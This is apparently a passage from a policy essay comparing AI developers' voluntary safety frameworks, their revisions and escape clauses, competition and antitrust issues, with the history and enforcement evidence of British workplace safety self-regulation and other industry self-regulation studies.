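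The rule against owning stock is sensible because a trustee in the worked example would receive none of the company's $10bn, and so would have no obvious financial reason to accept a higher risk than the public should. But the trustees seldom have to approve a release, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most of these decisions under Anthropic's framework. The trust can influence what kind of company Anthropic is by choosing directors, but this is a slow way to stop the release of one dangerous model.

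The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would reduce their potential financial gains and losses by the same proportion. Suppose a founder owns 2 per cent of the company in the example. The release would earn this founder $200m, and a disaster would cost them up to $10bn. After the founder gives away 80 per cent of the shares, those amounts fall to $40m and $2bn, so the break-even risk remains 2 per cent. The pledge may still help by making money matter less compared with the founder's own life, reputation and conscience. The founders can also keep their vote after giving the shares away, so the people in control could end up with relatively little money at stake.

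These arrangements mainly protect Anthropic's leaders from investors who want more profit. That helps if the leaders want to give up revenue for safety, as Amodei says they have done. It would equally protect leaders who had become careless, since shareholders worried about a disaster could not outvote them either. The founders' control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Neither arrangement gives a vote to the people outside the company, who would bear nine-tenths of the loss in the example.

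## Does competition wear down safety rules that a company sets for itself?

Cautious founders who keep control of their company still have to decide what to do when a less cautious rival is about to overtake it. Several critics of the Robens report thought that pressure to produce would defeat any safety rules a firm had written. Studies of British industry offer good evidence that hurry defeats such rules, but weaker evidence that competition between firms does.

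### Shortcuts on the shop floor

The five accidents that Nichols and Armstrong studied followed much the same pattern. Something had gone wrong with the production process, and the men broke one of the company's safety rules because this was a quicker or easier way to keep it running or restart it. Breakdowns were fairly common and so were the shortcuts, which usually hurt nobody. The firm never repealed its rules, but the men found it hard to follow them and also satisfy foremen who wanted production restored.

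The firm took safety seriously by the standards of the time, so its accidents are better evidence than a bad employer's would be. But Nichols and Armstrong did not compare departments under more pressure with those under less, so they could not say how many accidents the pressure caused. They also did not study competition, and a foreman can press for output even in a state monopoly, which has no competitors.

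A firm's accident record may not show this kind of decay. Just before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, the refinery's reportable incident rate was about a third of the industry's. Managers had put off maintenance on safety-critical equipment, which saved money and did not affect the incident rate until the explosion.

### The hurry for North Sea oil

In *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982), W. G. Carson examined a whole industry that was in a hurry. Using official accident records, he found that offshore workers died at several times the rate of workers in construction or mining. He thought most of the accidents had well-known remedies and were much more ordinary than the usual explanation suggested, which was that the workers were operating at the limits of technology in a violent sea.

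Carson blamed what he called the "political economy of speed". British governments were short of foreign currency and wanted North Sea oil ashore quickly, so they were reluctant to let safety requirements delay it. The Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and workers' safety, and it kept responsibility for safety even after ministers extended the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 offshore in 1977.

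Carson could not compare the North Sea with the same oilfields developed more slowly, and the sea itself presumably caused some of the extra deaths. The workforce was also small and changed quickly, which makes the death rates uncertain. Six years after his book appeared, the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 men died. The government then moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, as critics of the old arrangement had wanted.

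In Carson's account, the pressure came largely from the state, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than a case driven simply by company greed. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that government policy had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". A government that wants its own country's companies to win may be reluctant to slow them down.

### Nine versions in three years

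The factory rules decayed in practice while the text stayed the same. AI developers have revised their texts openly, which makes the changes much easier to follow. Anthropic's public log lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The main changes went in both directions:

| Date | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed tests or safety margins |
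| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
| February 2026 | Public Risk Reports and safety goals; outside review in some cases | Strictest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
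| July 2026 | Public Risk Reports must show where Anthropic removed material | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Most of the reasons Anthropic gave for the changes before 2026 had nothing to do with rivals. It said that testing every three months made its teams hurry, and it admitted finishing its latest round three days late. A longer interval may well produce better tests, but it is a little uncomfortable that the company doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline.

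The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's stronger security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the same month that it first put the standard into effect, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to use an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, although an employee who stole a model could also publish it. It is at least as plausible that the company found the original standard difficult to meet in time, but the text does not show which reason mattered more.

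### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's May 2025 policy limited what the company could train once it had a model that needed the stronger security standard. Anthropic promised to "pause training" if a new model became equally capable during training, and to resume only after it had put the standard in place and shown that it was sufficient for that model.

The old commitment was never quite as unconditional as it looked. Under a footnote in the same policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

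In its rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. It described a "collective action problem", in which one developer pauses, the others carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It then separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

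A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
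- **Everyone is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay. It promises no delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. It also promises no delay when it is uncertain about other companies, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has an appendix on competitors. The conditions on these promises probably matter more now that the company has declared its research threshold met.

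Anthropic gave reasons for the rewrite besides competition. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company could not build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise on paper by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

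The research organisation GovAI took a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That honesty gives the policy an advantage over a factory rule that everyone ignores. But Anthropic changed its most demanding commitments before they had forced it to stop, so nobody can know whether they would have worked.

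### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI introduced its own version of the escape clause on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line.

The full clause is stricter than that sentence. OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, and it may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

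Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten and OpenAI scores eight. If a rival releases a comparable model with a score of three, the last condition would let OpenAI lower its score to four. Two companies that both followed the clause could not cause each other's scores to fall this way, since neither may fall below the other. But one careless company that didn't follow it could lead both to drop almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition, and several companies could each make a reduction that looked harmless by itself.

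The same revision also tightened some rules, for example by requiring separate reports on whether safeguards worked. But OpenAI moved political persuasion out of the framework and put nuclear risks in a category for further research. When Astra approached the Critical threshold in August 2026, OpenAI added costly monitoring, as Constantin reported, instead of looking for a rival with weaker safeguards to justify doing less.

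Google DeepMind has also been adding to its framework, introducing "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas in April 2026. The company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025).

So the frameworks have weakened in some ways but not others. Developers have mostly added thresholds, reports and reviews, which are relatively small burdens, while Anthropic in particular has loosened the rules most likely to make it stop. This is roughly what one would expect if competition were the problem, but also if companies had discovered that their first drafts were unrealistic.

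### Why it is hard to wait alone

A simple game shows why a company might release a model even if it would prefer that everyone waited. Two companies each have a powerful new model and can release it now or wait for better safeguards. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the company.

| What the companies do | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 each | 4 each |
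| One releases and the other waits | Releaser 5, other 1 | Releaser 3, other 1 |
| Both release | 2 each | 0 each |

Without a penalty, a company gets 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting if its rival waits. If its rival releases, it gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better either way, so both companies release and get 2, although each would get 4 if both waited.

With the penalty, each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, waiting gives 4 and releasing gives 3. If the rival releases, waiting gives 1 and releasing gives 0. Both companies therefore wait, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, but a penalty of 2 works only if the chance of incurring it is more than half.

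A company can impose the penalty on itself, for example by making a promise that would be embarrassing to break. But if only one company does so, it waits and gets 1, while its rival releases and gets 5. In February 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid this situation.

The companies may be more cautious than the game assumes. Suppose there is no penalty, but their leaders dislike taking risks alone, so being the only one to release is worth 3 to them instead of 5. Each company would then prefer to wait if the other waited, but would still release if the other released. To wait, they would need only good reason to trust each other, not a penalty. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its competitors are careful makes sense in this version of the game.

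Companies also face this choice more than once. If each will wait only as long as the other does, a company that releases early gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round. Waiting is then worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. But a company that thinks the next model will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a more detailed race. Developers can take precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, then by the paper's formulas private and common interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, taking the risk is better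 even for the developers as a group.

A 30 per cent chance of disaster would be unacceptable for most of the dangers in AI safety frameworks. The model allows it because the disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas a real catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. In a more useful test, Han and colleagues let developers agree to be safe and punished only those that broke the agreement. In the range where interests conflicted, this produced more safety than punishment without agreements. The result is theoretical and assumes that companies copy successful competitors, but it suggests that voluntary promises can help if companies are punished for breaking them.

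### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In the "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and benefits from it, so its rivals want to copy it. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a practice like this. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

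In terms of the game, he thinks waiting earns a company more than the table shows. If a reputation for care brought in staff and customers worth more than 1 point, releasing would no longer be the better choice. Such a reputation could well be worth that much to a company that depends on a few researchers who could work anywhere.

There is some evidence that one company's safety measures can lead rivals to adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic with frameworks of their own, and Anthropic points out that some companies also adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. But Anthropic also found that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about risks that it hoped for. Copying a document or a filter costs less than delaying a product, so these examples don't prove that rivals will delay a product too.

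Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, which speeds up everyone else by staying ahead. His account of recruiting depends on Anthropic being an attractive place to work, and a company that fell far behind because of its caution might stop being one.

### The pause of November 2026

The best evidence that a developer can resist competition is Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026. Anthropic paused without waiting for a law or for its rivals to do the same. A company playing the simple game above would have waited for one or the other.

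As of 5 December the announcement was less than a week old, too early to say how much the pause would cost Anthropic or how long it would last. A company that pauses general release can also still train models and use them internally. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

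Earlier pauses were short. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after its first warning. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model in the first half of 2026, called for an industry slowdown, and then released the model anyway. A short delay can still be valuable if the company uses it to build safeguards, but it is less reassuring if the safeguards take a year to build and the company can wait only a month because of competition.

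### Could the companies agree on limits?

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

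Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at a task without making it much better at predicting text.

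If Kaplan is right, companies under a perplexity limit would keep racing on whatever the limit failed to measure. Even so, the exchange is encouraging because two close rivals discussed in public how to slow down together, and one gave the other figures for checking compliance. In the version of the game where each company will wait if the other does, they need this kind of information more than anything else. Other developers would have to join too, since an agreement between two companies would do little to restrain a third.

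### The antitrust problem

An agreement to delay new models might be illegal, because US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Such an agreement looks a lot like a cartel, since customers get a worse choice of products and the companies avoid having to compete.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

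The subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed. A company may decide by itself to hold back a model and may say publicly that the whole industry should slow down. Companies may also ask the government together for stricter rules. They cannot safely promise each other to wait, though such a promise would make waiting less risky for each of them.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers could argue that they would still compete on price and quality and were agreeing only on safety standards, but a joint decision to delay products would be harder to defend than a shared testing method.

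Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled the case without a trial. AI developers could similarly agree on a low common safety standard, and none of them would then have a commercial reason to exceed it.

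The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test results and warn each other about dangerous capabilities, but it probably would not make them confident enough to agree on release dates. British employers could use the codes of practice under the 1974 Act without worrying about competition law, because a public authority had approved them. Government limits on AI would also avoid much of the problem, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

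## What happens when a broken promise carries no penalty?

A shared law would spare AI companies the antitrust problem, but it would slow them down only if they expected someone to enforce it. Before 1974, British factory owners were subject to many laws, which they commonly broke, and they were very rarely taken to court for it. Critics of the Robens report took this as a warning about what firms do when neglecting safety has no consequences. The British record does not settle whether penalties would have made the factories safer, and the best evidence on that question comes from other places.

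### The inspectors' files

Carson's *White-Collar Crime and the Enforcement of Factory Legislation* (1970) examined the Factory Inspectorate's files on 200 firms in one district of south-east England. Between 1961 and 1966, inspectors recorded about 3,800 offences at these firms, and every firm had committed at least two. Only about 1.5 per cent of the inspectors' enforcement decisions were to prosecute. They normally wrote to the firm to point out the problem, and often wrote again if it ignored the letter.

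The total does not measure how dangerous the firms were, since an offence could be an unfenced machine or a notice missing from a wall. It also leaves out offences the inspectors missed.

Prosecution was also rare nationally. The inspectorate prosecuted 1,812 people or firms under the Factories Act in 1973 (Hansard, 1974). The Act covered 204,798 workplaces at the end of 1971 (Hansard, 1972), so a workplace's chance of prosecution in a given year was roughly 1 in 113. A firm that cared only about fines would spend £500 a year on a precaution only if it expected a fine of more than £56,500, which was far more than magistrates imposed.

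Historians also call the inspectors' compliance approach "negotiated compliance", because inspector and employer in effect bargained over how to fix a breach and by when. Sirrs traces the method to the nineteenth century, when inspectors were few and disliked prosecuting middle-class businessmen, many of whom were magistrates themselves. The Home Office, which employed the inspectors, also preferred to avoid conflict. By 1875 Alexander Redgrave, one of the most senior inspectors, was calling prosecution "the very last thing we should take up".

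A century later the policy had hardly changed. In 1970 a minister defended the number of prosecutions by saying that most accidents did not result from breaches of the law (Hansard, 1970). Two years later another minister listed what inspectors considered before prosecuting, including the seriousness of the breach and the company's attitude to its legal obligations (Hansard, 1972). Two firms with the same unguarded machine could therefore be treated differently because of their attitudes to those obligations.

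The Robens committee approved of this. It thought that prosecution and punishment were "largely an irrelevance" for most breaches of safety law, and wanted to reserve them for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. The TUC, by contrast, had asked for more vigorous enforcement, without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

### The case for persuasion

Inspectors had better reasons for their restraint than deference to magistrates. Keith Hawkins, a socio-legal scholar who spent years observing British inspectors, defended them in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 1990 against critics who wanted more prosecutions. An inspector mainly wants the hazard removed. A prosecution takes months and punishes the firm for something it has already done, while a conversation may get a dangerous machine fenced the same week. Inspectors also visit rarely and depend on managers for information, which managers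 will share less readily if they expect to end up in court. In Hawkins's account, the threat of prosecution stays in the background and leads managers to take the inspector's advice seriously.

The Chief Inspector of Factories, John Plumbe, made much the same argument in 1970. He warned that if inspectors took everything they could to court, firms would stop asking them for advice and standards would suffer.

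Some of the regulators' restraint came from sympathy. Commercial Motor's *Looking at Legislation* (1985) quoted a remark that industrial pollution inspectorates would be loath to fine a firm that had broken the law only because it could not afford to comply. The magazine, written for road hauliers, pointed out that nobody treated hauliers so kindly. This casts doubt on the idea that persuasion is the natural way to regulate business, since other enforcement agencies evidently managed without it.

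In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine persuasion and punishment. They proposed that a regulator should start with advice and, if the firm resists, escalate to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator should return to milder measures when the firm cooperates.

The ladder is useful because a regulator cannot tell at the outset which firms mean well. If it punishes everyone immediately, it antagonises firms that would have complied after a telephone call, and if it only ever persuades, the others will ignore it. By starting gently, it gets compliance from the willing firms with little effort and loses a little time with the unwilling ones. But this works only if firms believe that the regulator will escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators with the most severe punishments available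 would seldom have to use them.

One step on Ayres and Braithwaite's regulatory ladder is enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the firm can be punished for breaking them. The firm contributes its knowledge of its own processes, and the regulator stops it from writing rules that are too easy to meet. AI safety frameworks resemble the first part of this scheme, because the developer writes the rules. But when the first frameworks appeared, no regulator had to approve them and no court could punish a company for breaking them, although California and the European Union have since introduced some penalties. Anyone who cites Ayres and Braithwaite in support of voluntary frameworks is therefore relying on the lowest step and leaving out the ones above it.

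### When the pressure eases

Tombs and Whyte doubt that the harsher penalties at the top of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid survive in practice. Braithwaite advised regulators to "walk softly and carry a big stick", but they reply that British policy encouraged leniency and discouraged tough enforcement. They expect regulation to degrade once governments cut back inspection while unions are weak.

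They tested the argument on the Health and Safety Executive's own figures for the Labour governments after 1997, which were keen to reduce "burdens on business". In 2005 a review for the Treasury by Philip Hampton recommended cutting inspections by up to a third, or about a million a year across all regulators, and giving firms more advice instead. By then the decline in enforcement had already begun:

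| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | 1999/00 to 2007/08 | Halved |
| Improvement notices, which give a firm time to correct a breach | 2002/03 to 2007/08 | Down 44% |
| Investigations of major injuries | 2001/02 to 2006/07 | Down 43% |
| Inspections by the Executive's largest division | 2002/03 to 2004/05 | Down 26% |

The fall in improvement notices is the most informative of these, because inspectors who were merely replacing punishment with persuasion should have issued more notices as prosecutions declined. Both fell, while the Executive was also losing staff. One inspector told Tombs and Whyte that "being a good thief taker counts for nothing".

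Their choice of dates slightly exaggerates the decline, because improvement notices had risen by 46 per cent in the five years before 2002/03. An internal audit makes it less likely that better behaviour by firms fully explains the fall in enforcement. *A crisis of enforcement* (Tombs and Whyte, 2008) reports that in 2006 the Executive reviewed a random sample of 126 of its investigations. Seven had led to prosecution, but the auditors thought that 19 should have. The cases that inspectors should have prosecuted but didn't included a death and six major injuries.

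The decline continued after Labour left office. Prosecutions fell by another 23 per cent in 2018/19, to what was then a record low, according to the British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low*. The Executive thought, though, that an unusually large number of trainee inspectors might be part of the reason.

A work-related death in Britain is still quite likely to bring a penalty. Ozdemir (2023) followed 759 such deaths between 2008 and 2016 and found that about 46 per cent led to punishment under safety law, while 31.4 per cent led to no prosecution or no punishment. But in 2006/07 the Health and Safety Executive investigated only 10.5 per cent of major injuries, and it did not investigate 62 per cent of amputations. A firm that takes a risk and causes no harm, or only a non-fatal injury, will probably not hear from anyone. This is more worrying for AI than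 the record on deaths, because a safety framework is meant to stop a company before the first disaster.

### Did fewer prosecutions mean more injuries?

Tombs and Whyte write that the trends they describe do not show that more workers will be killed or injured, and that the injury data are too flawed to settle the matter. Comparing employers' reports with household surveys suggests that employers report only about a quarter of the non-fatal injuries they should. A fall in reported injuries may just mean that firms are reporting a smaller share of them.

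Deaths are much harder to hide, and Sarah Albon, who heads the Executive, says employee deaths have fallen by around 85 per cent in the 50 years since the 1974 Act. In 1974, 651 employees died, so that leaves about 100 deaths a year. O'Neill (2025), who edits the campaigning magazine *Hazards*, thinks the Executive is far too lenient with employers, but he quotes Albon's figure in *Flatlining* and does not dispute it.

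The 1974 Act does not explain all of the fall in deaths. Coal mines, steelworks and shipyards closed, and the people who would once have worked in them went into shops and offices. Researchers estimate the effect of this shift by calculating how many people would have died if every industry had kept its old death rate and only the number of people working in it had changed. Jukka Takala and Päivi Hämäläinen attributed 24 per cent of the fall over one ten-year period to this move into safer work. The other 76 per cent came from everything else, including regulation, better machines and better emergency medicine. The figure may well be different for the whole half-century, which includes the years when British heavy industry shrank fastest.

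Deaths were also falling long before Robens. By Sirrs's figures, the death rate among factory workers fell by about three-quarters between the 1900s and the 1960s, under the detailed rules that the committee disliked. That is a little over 2 per cent a year, compared with nearly 4 per cent a year since 1974. The comparison favours the 1974 Act, but it is rough, because the earlier figure is based on the death rate in factories and the later one on the number of deaths in all kinds of work.

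Workplace deaths in Britain kept falling for years after 2000, the period in which critics say enforcement collapsed. This counts against their claim that self-regulation fails without enforcement. Critics can reply that deaths would have fallen faster with more inspectors. O'Neill adds that the number of workers killed or seriously injured, around 18,000 a year, has now stopped falling. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, a review of a recent book on the 50 years since Robens, finds the book's account of "regulatory incapacity" convincing. None of this shows what would have happened with stricter enforcement, because Britain never tried it.

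Breaches remain common where inspectors look for them. Hazards reports that inspectors found 84 per cent of 33 businesses breaking the law during two days on the Isle of Wight in 2023, and 65 per cent of 71 businesses in South Yorkshire in 2022. Inspectors may have picked places where they expected trouble, so these percentages can't be generalised to all British businesses, but they suggest that what Carson found in the files was not peculiar to the 1960s.

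### Chemical companies without sanctions

A better test compares firms that made a promise with similar firms that did not. The US chemical industry made this comparison possible after a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Its trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, and every member had to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the programme's first decade, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

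Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that some 3,600 American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. The programme had attracted dirtier firms to begin with, and King and Lenox concluded that some joined to improve their reputation without doing much of what it required.

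Using a longer run of data, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

But the same two researchers also studied accidents at nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. A likely reason the programme worked for accidents but not for pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on people who live nearby. Firms kept the promises that were in their own interest, and a code of practice may have helped them do so competently.

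If that is right, a developer would probably keep the parts of an AI safety framework that serve its own interests, even without a penalty for dropping them. Protecting a model from theft, for example, also protects the company's most valuable property. Preventing a customer from using the model to attack a third party is more like controlling pollution, because the harm falls mainly on others, though a spectacular enough attack would damage the developer too.

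### When firms keep their word

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered reduced penalties in return. Short and Toffel wanted to know which plants actually improved after making this commitment.

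Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and much less likely to if they had a poor record of obeying the law. These findings support the critics, but plants were also more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel attribute this to managers treating a commitment as a formality when they feel forced into it, but feeling some obligation when they chose it.

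Some of the British safety committees that firms set up under threat of legislation may have been formalities of this kind. Short and Toffel would probably have expected more from committees that firms set up willingly, if inspectors kept visiting.

Most frontier developers met the better of these two conditions, because they published their frameworks before any law required them to. The other condition, close monitoring by a regulator, was mostly missing.

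### Choosing firms by lottery

Comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms are usually misleading because inspectors go where accidents have already happened. Inspected firms therefore look more dangerous, even when inspection has made them safer. California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem in some of its inspections by choosing firms at random from dangerous industries.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson treated the state's random workplace inspections as an experiment. A Harvard announcement, reprinted in Capital & Main's *Study*, called theirs the first evaluation of such a "clinical trial". The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent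 more. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced jobs, sales or a firm's chances of survival.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that outside pressure makes workplaces safer, but it doesn't show which part of an inspection matters. California's inspectors give advice as well as fines, so Hawkins could reasonably attribute the result to persuasion.

Amelia Haviland and colleagues separated the effect of inspections from that of fines in a 2012 study of Pennsylvania manufacturers with between 20 and 250 employees. Injuries fell by an average of 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a fine. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect. Inspectors did not fine plants at random, and a plant with obvious faults has more room to improve, so the gap may exaggerate what a fine does. But the finding is hard to reconcile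 with the view that punishment is largely irrelevant.

Bad publicity can also be a penalty. In 2009 the US federal workplace safety agency began issuing a press release whenever it fined a firm more than a certain amount. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared workplaces near firms fined just above the cut-off with those near firms fined just below it. It found that after a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed 73 per cent fewer violations. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

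Johnson's result gives some support to defenders of voluntary AI commitments. Embarrassment could be a serious penalty for AI developers, because they compete for customers and scarce staff, and journalists watch them far more closely than they watched a Pennsylvania machine shop. But the press releases could announce violations only because a government inspector had already established them.

### Eight promises to the White House

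The longest record of AI companies' voluntary promises begins in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 items and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had fulfilled them. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They gave each item a one if the evidence was sufficient and a zero if not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team discussed those they scored differently.

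The scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores. Because roughly half the final scores were positive, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy".

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple bottom with 13 per cent. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. The earlier group had only two months longer to act, so time hardly explains the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, and some of the later companies hardly developed models at all. A selection of the items shows how uneven the results were:

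| What the company promised | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Have its own staff attack its models to find weaknesses | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed dangers in such attacks | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
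| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them advertise, such as announcing what a new model can do. Any developer would want to do that even without a promise to the White House.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because the data company Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies did not publish sufficient evidence. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next to last, or close to it, at 34 per cent. That is more surprising, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

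### What a company's own documents can prove

A company could score zero in this study without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing about how, because describing its defenses would help thieves. The low score for security therefore reflects how little companies disclose more than how well they protect their weights.

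A score of one also doesn't prove that the company kept its promise in any useful sense. Wang and colleagues accepted published statements as evidence and gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was also taking steps in the wrong one. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The highest-scoring commitment, labelling AI-made pictures and sound, reached 92 per cent partly because companies that made neither got full marks automatically. The eight that made either averaged 84 per cent.

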